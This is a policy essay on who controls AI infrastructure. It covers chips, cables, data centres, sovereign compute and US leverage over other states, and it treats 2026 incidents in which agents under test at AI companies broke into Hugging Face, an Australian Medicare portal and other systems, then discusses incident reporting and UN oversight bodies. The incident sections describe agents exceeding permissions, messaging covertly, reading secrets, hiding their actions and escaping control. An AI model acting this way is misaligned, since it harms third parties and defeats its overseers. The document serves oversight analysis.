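Undersea cables carry nearly all the data that crosses oceans. State telephone monopolies and groups of telecom companies laid most of the older ones. Since the 2010s, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have paid for many of the new ones because they need to move huge amounts of data between their data centres. Google owns some outright, such as Dunant, which links the United States and France. Four manufacturers lay most of the long cables: SubCom of the United States, Alcatel Submarine Networks of France, NEC of Japan and HMN Tech of China. The French state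 bought 80% of Alcatel Submarine Networks from Nokia at the end of 2024 because it considered the business important.

It is harder to say who owns the data. Much of the text used to train AI models comes from the public web. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, drew about 60% of its training mix from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that a non-profit offers free to anyone. The people who wrote the text may hold copyright in it, but that has given them only limited control. In 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought. He did not excuse its use of pirated copies, and the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

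User data is more exclusive. Google has its users' searches and videos, Meta has its users' posts, and OpenAI has the conversations of around a billion people. Competitors can't copy these collections from the web. Privacy law gives users some rights over their records, but a government that wants to know how people use a chatbot must usually ask the company.

The chain ends with the frontier models. Pilz and colleagues note that American companies trained 18 of the 25 largest models by compute. Poleg finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all the training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

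### Why ownership concentrated

A leading chip factory costs more than $20 billion up front. A manufacturer needs very large orders to recover that money, and by filling them its engineers also learn how to get more working chips out of each silicon wafer. The company with the most customers therefore tends to improve fastest. Samsung, TSMC's nearest rival, still has to raise its yield of working chips in its newest process to win more orders for advanced chips, according to Counterpoint Research.

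ASML worked on EUV machines for some two decades before manufacturers could use them in volume. Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in the company in 2012, partly to fund that work. A new competitor would have to spend years catching up while its likely customers went on buying from ASML.

Data centres need less specialised knowledge but even more money. Amazon expected its capital spending to reach $200 billion in 2026, over 50% more than in 2025, according to Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rose 29% in Q4 2025* (2026). The most expensive government supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues found, Frontier and El Capitan in the United States, cost about $600 million each. Governments could in principle borrow more than Amazon, but they build a few machines for research and don't have a billion paying users to justify building more. Companies used their earlier machines to make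 AI products, which attracted investors whose money paid for larger machines.

The need for electricity favours the same companies, because few buyers can reserve enough power years ahead or pay for their own generators. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households, and Pilz and colleagues project that the leading system in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts if the trend continues.

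Some companies also own several layers. Google designs chips, runs data centres and a cloud service, owns cables, trains frontier models and offers them to people who already use its search engine. It can spread the cost of a chip design over all these businesses, whereas a company that makes only chips or only models has to recover its costs from one.

Governments helped create this structure by taking the early risks and then leaving most of the ownership to others. In 1995 the US National Science Foundation retired its internet backbone and left the traffic to commercial networks. Two years later, 69 governments agreed through the World Trade Organization to open their telecom markets, and the Clinton administration declared that the private sector should lead the development of electronic commerce. Public money had also paid for much of the underlying technology. US national laboratories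 did early research on EUV, and Taiwan's government provided nearly half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, the new owner of Colossus, also runs Starlink, a satellite internet service. As the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on another satellite network, which Ukraine's army used. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, publicly asked Musk for Starlink. SpaceX switched it on within hours. Ukrainian forces soon depended on it to command troops and fly drones.

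In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Starlink did not work there. Ukrainian officials asked Musk to extend the coverage, and he refused. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, first wrote that Musk had switched the service off during the attack, but later corrected this to say that the coverage had never been on. Musk said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. He also said that US sanctions prevented him from serving Crimea without the government's approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from President Biden.

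In July 2025, Reuters cited sources who said Musk had ordered engineers in late September 2022 to cut Starlink coverage in parts of southern Ukraine that Ukrainian troops were trying to retake. The sources said the troops lost contact with one another. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Ukraine had the terminals and full legal authority over its own airwaves, but it could not make a foreign company's satellites transmit. The US government did have authority over SpaceX and, by Musk's account, could have overruled him on Crimea but did not. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, so the US government also had a contract with SpaceX. Ukraine was still vulnerable to a cutoff. Reuters reported in February 2025 that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink to press Ukraine into a minerals deal. Musk denied this.

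### The prosecutor's email account

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences. In November 2024 its judges issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister. President Trump responded in February 2025 with an order that allowed sanctions on the court's staff and named its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. US companies and citizens who provide services to a sanctioned person risk heavy fines or prison.

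In May 2025 AP reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Many European politicians took this as proof that an American company could disable an international court. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in June that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout a process that ended with the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, but declined to explain exactly how this had happened.

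Both accounts can be true. Khan lost his account, while the court as a whole kept its email and other Microsoft services. It is unclear whether Microsoft cut him off itself or left the court to do it. Either way, the pressure came from the US government, and the ICC had no equivalent power to protect its prosecutor. Sanctions can also affect much more than one account. Nicolas Guillou, a French ICC judge whom the United States sanctioned in August 2025, later described how American companies had closed his accounts.

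Musk's refusal over Crimea was a company's own decision, at least by the first reason he gave. Microsoft had far less choice when Khan lost his email, because that resulted from a decision in Washington. Accounts of "private power" over states often treat the two episodes as the same thing despite this difference.

### How private hubs can strengthen a state

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 paper by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains why a state can gain power when private networks grow. They observed that global networks tend to develop a few hubs through which most traffic passes. A state with jurisdiction over a hub can demand the information that flows through it (the "panopticon effect") and can shut an opponent out of the network (the "chokepoint effect"). In the terms used so far, these are powers to know and to stop, and they can extend to countries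 where the state has no officials.

Their main example was SWIFT, a Belgian company owned by banks, which carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained records of foreign transfers from SWIFT's data centre in Virginia. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 on the European Union's orders, after US pressure. In 2018 it cut off many of them again under the threat of US sanctions, although European governments wanted trade with Iran to continue.

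AI and cloud companies give the United States hubs of the same kind. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of them, but these were large and made up 48% of the total investment. Among projects with a stated AI purpose, the American share of investment was 56%. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total. These figures are uncertain, because 36% of the investment has no identified operator and information on Chinese projects is scarce. Even so, the US government may have some legal power over about half of the computing capacity that other countries built or planned partly because they wanted it on their own soil.

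Farrell and Newman argue that a state can gain power from a hub only if it has both jurisdiction over the hub and institutions able to use it, and many governments have neither. The power weakens with use, because other countries start looking for ways around the hub. Tech Policy Press's *The Open Internet Was Always American. Now It's a Weapon* argues that allies accepted American dominance of chips, cloud services and cables for decades because Washington rarely used it against them.

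Other host states also have strong powers over private infrastructure. They can refuse a licence, as the United States in effect did with a cable that Google and Facebook had planned to land in Hong Kong. US security agencies advised against the Hong Kong connection in 2020, and the companies dropped it although much of the cable was already on the seabed. States can also refuse electricity, as Ireland's grid operator has done to most new data centres around Dublin since 2021. In 2022 Meta dropped its plan for a large data centre at Zeewolde after Dutch politicians turned against it. Courts can obtain company records too. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted, for use in a copyright case. OpenAI objected but complied.

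Governments can even take over a company's decisions, though the consequences may be serious. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order to do this at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, under a 1952 law. China responded by blocking chip exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

### Which states have lost control

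The United States has gained more control than any other state. It has jurisdiction over the companies that design most AI chips, own most of the compute and run the largest clouds, and it can use those companies abroad in ways it never could use its own supercomputers. When its national laboratories owned the leading machines, the government knew what they were computing, but it has since lost that knowledge. Pilz and colleagues warn that governments increasingly lack data even on how much AI infrastructure is in their own countries. Congress still has the legal authority to require companies to report this information.

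The Chinese state has kept firm control of the country's companies. Private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent run many of its data centres but need state licences, and the state owns the main telecom carriers. But China still depends on foreign technology for the best chips.

The Netherlands has jurisdiction over ASML and Taiwan over TSMC, two companies that the whole industry needs. Neither government can use this power freely, because both depend on the United States for security, and ASML's machines contain American technology.

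Most other European governments have lost a good deal of control since the 1980s, when they owned the telephone networks and could decide who connected to what. Companies from outside the European Union now supply more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to a European Commission figure reported in Dawn's *Envoy warns EU to side with US in 'AI war' with China* (2026). European governments can still fine these companies, tax them and refuse them permits, and the companies need the European market. But the governments cannot make a foreign company keep a service running against orders from its home government. Dawn describes the resulting fear in Brussels of a "kill switch" on American cloud computing.

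The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports that more than 150 countries have almost no AI compute. These countries therefore had little control over compute to lose. They depend on decisions made in other countries and can usually respond only by regulating or blocking a service at home. International organisations are in an even weaker position because they have no market to close or electricity to withhold.

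### Sovereign compute and what it buys

Many governments now pay for "sovereign compute", AI hardware on their own soil and partly under their control. Richardson and colleagues studied projects with about $360 billion in existing and planned investment, much of it private. Domestic companies were the identified operators for only 11% of that investment, or 19% when counting only AI projects.

Publicly funded machines have been useful for research but are small by commercial standards. JUPITER, which opened in Germany in September 2025, cost about €500 million and has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, roughly comparable to H100s. OpenAI was using about 70 times as much compute by the end of that year. India's government subsidises researchers' and start-ups' access to about 38,000 AI chips. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025 for a handful of "gigafactories" with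 about 100,000 advanced chips each. Amazon alone expected to spend more than eight times that sum in 2026.

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* explains that the proposal sets four levels of sovereignty for cloud services, with stricter requirements for European ownership and location for more sensitive work. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), which draws on workshops with officials and companies, found that Europe's political commitment to digital autonomy was advancing faster than its technical, legal and administrative ability to achieve it.

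American companies also sell sovereignty, offering data centres that keep a customer's data in one country, sometimes with local staff or a local partner in charge. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products can increase domestic control but often leave customers dependent on foreign providers in a different way. In June 2025, an executive of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's consent.

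The Trump administration argues that governments should stop trying to own every layer of AI. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, calls his alternative "innovation sovereignty". He told a summit of partner countries in Washington on 25 June 2026 that the real measure of sovereignty is the "ability to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Two days earlier, according to Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, he had warned that countries which set out to own their compute, data and models would build small copies of last year's technology and fall a generation behind. Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, told the summit that companies had built the technology and that people should give up the "myth" of global AI governance through bodies such as the UN.

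Helberg is right about the cost, because no country can reproduce the work of ASML, TSMC and Nvidia at a sensible price. Even the United States relies on ASML and TSMC. In *The Case Against the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package*, Nagrath (2026) adds that Europe would weaken its own economy and help China if it shut out the leading cloud computing and chip companies. A government that insists on domestic suppliers may leave its hospitals and businesses with worse tools for years.

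But a country can contribute to breakthroughs and still lose access to the results. Dutch engineers build the machines on which every advanced chip depends, yet the court that had trouble with its prosecutor's email is also in the Netherlands. Helberg's definition leaves out the risk that most worries European governments, that Washington might order American companies to stop serving them. The US government also benefits from European dependence, and its policy is inconsistent. Consensus Drift quotes its AI export programme as promising foreign buyers "sovereign infrastructure" that is "under your control".

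Sovereign compute offers some protection against that risk even when the chips are American. If the United States cut off a rented cloud service, the customer could lose it the same day. The United States could also block sales of new chips, but chips that a local operator already owned would normally keep running until they wore out or became obsolete. That could give a country a few years to find another supplier. This protection depends on the operator really being local, and Richardson and colleagues show how often that is not the case.

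Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government identifies where it depends on foreign suppliers at each layer of AI infrastructure, spreads its purchases over several suppliers and makes sure it can move its data and software between them. This costs much less than building a national chip industry. The International Criminal Court took a similar step on a small scale in October 2025, when it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government.

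## The AI agent incidents of 2026: governments learned from the companies

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were training or testing broke into computer systems outside those companies. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task of many steps by itself, for instance by running programs and visiting websites. The dates of four incidents show how long it can take a government to find out about them.

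### Four incidents and their dates

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into its servers on 11–13 July, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face detected the attack itself, told law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI began to investigate on 19 July, after an alert about its own network. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

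The second case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June in Canberra (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government documents, reports that staff found the email a day and a half later and that the prime minister's office heard of it on 19 September. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia), the day OpenAI's and Anthropic's chief executives addressed the UN Security Council.

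According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked into three organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported at the time that Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly and that the cases went back to April. Google confirmed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest breach seems to be older.

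| | OpenAI: Hugging Face | OpenAI: Medicare | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 19 June | From April | May |
| Company knew | 20 July | By 12 August | By 30 July | By September |
| Company told those affected | 20 or 21 July | 10 September | Unclear | Unclear |
| Publication | 16 July (victim), 21 July (OpenAI) | 24 September | 30 July | September |
| Event to company's knowledge | 9 days | Up to 54 days | Up to 4 months | Up to 5 months |
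| Knowledge to notice | 1 day at most | At least 29 days | Unclear | Unclear |
| Event to publication | 5 days (victim), 10 days (OpenAI) | 97 days | 3–4 months for the earliest | 3–5 months |

OpenAI had some of the evidence well before 20 July, but the people who could have acted on it had not put it together. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

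### Who investigated, and by what right

OpenAI conducted its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack, with full access to its records and help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces part of their report.

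OpenAI could redact that report. The investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, 7–13 July, as one of the three investigators explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The alert of 27 June and the Medicare breach both came before that period. OpenAI's security team had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks when the company published its technical report on 26 August. Australia received the email fifteen days after that.

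Services Australia could search the logs of its own server, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. But those logs did not cover what OpenAI's agents had done elsewhere, so the government needed the company's account, which changed. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September included the same statement. Ten days later, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The company still said that the agent had not accessed individual patients' records.

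OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October. At the same hearing, Anthropic said it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee had to take this claim largely on trust. Parliament received almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November, after a senator asked for them, but these were the government's records.

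The Australian police did not open an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, though no court has tested this.

Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August over the Hugging Face attack, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. A company that receives a subpoena must produce the records or contest the demand, so Alabama had a legal power that METR and Redwood lacked. But it used this power only after OpenAI and Hugging Face had made the attack public.

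### What a duty to report could change

OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened. The company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after the breach. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could not have shortened that period, but it could have shortened the remaining 29 days. A 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to tell Australia by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A 72-hour limit, which European data protection law sets for reporting leaks of personal data, would have saved 26 days.

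The closest existing law in the United States is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the act's definition of such an incident concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the Medicare breach probably would not qualify. The Hugging Face attack might, because the definition also covers some cases of a model deceiving its developer to escape control. The act does not require a company to tell the victim. The EU AI Act also requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

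Older cybersecurity laws often require the victim to report an attack. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, for example, gives operators 12 hours to report the most serious attacks. That works only if the victim has noticed the attack, but Services Australia learned of this one from OpenAI.

An international agency could help with the simpler problem of knowing whom to tell. After the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Later that year, states adopted a convention that requires them to promptly warn other countries, directly or through the IAEA, of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The IAEA keeps a list of national contact points for such warnings. With a similar list for AI, OpenAI's email would have gone to a contact point instead of the public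 inbox, at almost no cost and with no inspectors. But the nuclear convention binds states, so an AI version would work only if each government first required its own companies to report to it.

Australia has started on the national part. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned after the breach, but it did not publish the review's findings. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty yet. The government also plans a regulator that could evaluate models itself and impose large penalties.

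### For and against mandatory reporting

A duty to report would require officials to define an incident, which is hard to do well. They may receive thousands of reports about agents that uploaded a harmless file if the definition is broad, but companies will decide that most awkward cases fall outside a narrow one. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring but did not disclose it, and later said this had not been a security incident.

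Mandatory reporting could also punish the companies that search hardest for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it reviewed "billions" of training and test runs. A competitor that never searched its logs would have nothing to report and would appear safer. Australia hopes to reduce this problem by giving companies that report on time some protection from penalties. That may encourage companies to report what they find, but less careful ones would still have little reason to search.

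Early publication can also help attackers. Services Australia didn't take the Medicare portal offline until 15 September, five days after OpenAI's email. Anyone who had read about the weakness before then could have tried to use it. That risk is a good reason to report to governments in confidence first, but it doesn't justify waiting 29 days to tell the portal's owner.

The main argument for a legal duty is that without one, the company decides who learns what and when. OpenAI introduced its own disclosure rules on 16 September, along with reports on six more incidents, the oldest from October 2025. It promised to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve third parties, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*.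 So a break-in at a government agency would probably have no fixed deadline.

Two days after OpenAI announced these rules, a member of the minister's staff in Canberra read about the deadlines in the news and asked whether the company was about to make the Medicare breach public. The security chief of Services Australia said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the agency's consent. Governments, too, sometimes prefer to delay bad news, so a reporting law should probably set a deadline for publication as well as for telling the authorities.

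OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they supported a duty to report incidents, according to *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental*. A company that discloses voluntarily gets bad press that quieter competitors avoid, and a common rule would remove that disadvantage.

### Access to logs and orders to halt

A standing right to logs would let an authority look for incidents that a company has missed or kept to itself. This right could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach, the longest part of the delay. US bank examiners already have a similar right to examine banks' records without first suspecting a crime. For AI, the closest law is again the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and in some cases evaluate the models itself. This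 power is weaker than continuous access because the Commission has to ask for specific things.

Outside inspectors would still have trouble using the logs. Nobody can read billions of runs, so inspectors would have to search them with software, perhaps with AI models made by the company under inspection. They might also misjudge what they found. OpenAI's staff saw the alert on 27 June, understood the system better than any inspector could, and let the test continue. Inspectors would have had less reason to want the test finished, but they might well have let it continue too.

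METR's proposal is more modest. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers. Civil aviation already has legally binding international rules for investigating accidents. The state where an accident happens leads the investigation, and the states of the airline and the manufacturer may send representatives. A similar rule for AI could have given Australia a right to the logs of the Medicare run and let American officials take part in the investigation.

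An order to halt testing would have been most useful in early July. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, repaired the affected system and resumed its tests, and the agents reached Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. An authority that knew about the May observations and the June alert could have prohibited further tests until OpenAI had explained both, as aviation regulators ground a type of aircraft after a crash. The authority would have needed reports of both, but not live monitoring of the agents.

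Existing law offers little of this kind. The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model on the European market, but the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was for internal research and never on sale. In the United States, a judge could order a company to stop a dangerous test, but someone would have to learn of the test and bring a case in time. A new international agency would face the same difficulty and would also need the host government's consent.

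### The case that voluntary disclosure worked

There is a respectable argument that no agency was needed to deal with the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and told the public within three days of its end. OpenAI identified itself as the source five days later, although nobody had publicly accused it. Its technical report disclosed embarrassing details, including that its agents had also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. Few governments have been as open about their own intelligence failures, and an international body would probably not have published anything faster.

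OpenAI also stopped some of its work, although no law required it to. It began shutting down the test runs on 19 July, locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs. According to its *Path to Astra*, it paused some reinforcement learning (training with rewards) for two weeks and did not start its largest planned run until 28 August. These pauses slowed the company in its race with competitors.

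This argument is strongest for Hugging Face, a technology company that spotted the attack. Services Australia did not notice the Medicare breach. OpenAI admitted some other incidents only after outsiders had reported them. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* says that Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long".

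The pauses have a similar weakness. OpenAI decided what to stop, how long to stop it and what would count as safe enough to start again. It started its largest planned run two days after publishing the report on the attack, which left most governments little time to read it. The decision may have been justified, but no outside authority had the right to examine the new safeguards first.

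## The United Nations' own AI bodies, from 2021 to the Bridgetown summit

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the United Nations already had a scientific panel on AI, and governments had held their first UN dialogue on AI governance days before. Neither the panel nor the dialogue had any right to question OpenAI. States had spent five years building institutions that could advise and discuss, but had never given them the power to inspect.

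### From UNESCO's Recommendation to the Global Digital Compact

In November 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first widely adopted global standard on AI ethics. Under the Recommendation, governments should not use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour).

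The UNESCO text is a recommendation, which only obliges members to submit it to their own authorities and report on what they have done with it, whereas a convention would have bound the states that ratified it. China, for example, accepted the text and kept its surveillance systems. The United States has jurisdiction over most of the largest AI companies, but it took no part in the agreement because it had left UNESCO in 2018. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

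UNESCO later added two practical tools. The Readiness Assessment Methodology is a long questionnaire that governments use to review their laws, institutions and skills. Officials use the Ethical Impact Assessment to examine the likely effects of a particular AI system. Both are useful to a ministry that has never dealt with AI, but they rely on governments to assess themselves.

In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, appointed a High-level Advisory Body of 39 experts, among them employees of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024. The body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. It recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund, a training network, an exchange on technical standards, a framework for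 data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

The advisory body also considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one, mainly because of timing. It wrote that states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. Its interim report of December 2023 had ranked the possible functions of an international institution roughly by difficulty, from scientific assessment to binding rules, and the final proposals mostly covered the easier ones.

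The experts recognized that AI develops so quickly that governments might respond too late if they waited for a clear threat. The experts therefore relied on scientific assessment and regular talks to give early warning. Scientific assessment can do this only if the scientists can see what is happening inside the companies, and the advisory body did not propose a right of access for them. By September 2026, Guterres wanted states to explore an institution that could "enable verification", as he said in support of a Finnish-Norwegian call on frontier models, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026).

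World leaders took up the proposals for a panel and a dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future. The Compact is a political commitment and is not legally binding. Russia still tried to add a clause against UN interference in domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider the amendment and then adopted the Pact without a vote.

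Negotiators needed eleven more months to agree on what the two new bodies could do. The Assembly's resolution of 26 August 2025, which also passed without a vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel must write annual reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and deal only with civilian AI (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). It may therefore report that a training method makes agents deceptive but may not tell governments to forbid it. The Dialogue is an annual meeting, open to all UN members, that cannot make binding decisions.

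### Forty scientists and two votes against

Guterres chose 40 names from more than 2,600 applicants and proposed them to the Assembly. The resolution allowed no more than two members from any country, and the list included two Americans and two Chinese. The Assembly appointed them to the Panel in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

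The American objection deserves more attention than the lopsided result suggests. Governments can choose scientists whose views suit them, and a body that begins by collecting evidence may later acquire a say in policy. The resolution offers some protection against the first danger. Members serve in their personal capacity, the UN staff who support them do not direct their work, and no UN body has to approve their findings. The ban on prescriptive reports addresses the second danger and is about as strict as such a rule can be.

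Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, lead the Panel. It published its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the appointments. IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) identifies the central finding as a widening gap between what AI can do and what governments can regulate. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, the Panel also warns in the 59-page report that countries will not share the benefits equally unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills and oversight. Hickok and colleagues write that the report presents evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions.

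Much of this was familiar to specialists. Bengio had also led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which appeared in February. The 2023 Bletchley summit had commissioned that series, and the report's advisory panel had representatives of 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The new Panel's report was for a wider audience. According to Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded, the Panel's co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries where nobody develops frontier AI.

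### What the Geneva dialogue produced

The Panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres announced four initiatives there: a pledge on child safety, a network for building AI skills, a global fund and a scheme for greater openness about AI's environmental effects. States and UN agencies also formed a coalition to protect children's rights, according to 5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children's rights at first UN AI Summit*. 5Rights had led the campaign for the coalition and was enthusiastic about the result.

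In January, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) had argued in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the UN must lead on AI governance and that the Dialogue should be inclusive and produce action. The meeting did much better on inclusion than on action. The pledges did not give any authority new information about a company's chips or models, and the fund had no money yet.

Guterres later said 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI. This cannot be literally true, since nearly all of them had accepted UNESCO's Recommendation five years earlier. He probably meant the summits and the groups run by richer countries, in which case his figure is close to the advisory body's count of 118 countries outside the main initiatives.

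### The brief on loss of control

The Panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI and the outside investigators had reported on the Hugging Face attack. This was quick for a UN body. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long named three conditions that could lead to it: the system has a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), it can pursue that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. Bengio said all three had occurred together in a real system at OpenAI.

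The Panel concluded that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, a failure that a company can fix with known methods. It also concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. This second problem is harder to fix. A safeguard that works on today's agents may fail once an agent understands it well enough to plan around it.

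The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The accompanying press release went further, stating that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a lot to conclude from a case that mostly concerns one company's agents, although the Panel also relied on wider research. The brief's narrower claim, that stopping these agents does not prove people could stop more capable ones, is much easier to defend.

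*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, notes in its summary that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This is a strong argument for an international body that collects incident reports. The Panel itself had to rely on other research, disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, and METR's investigation of a week that OpenAI had chosen.

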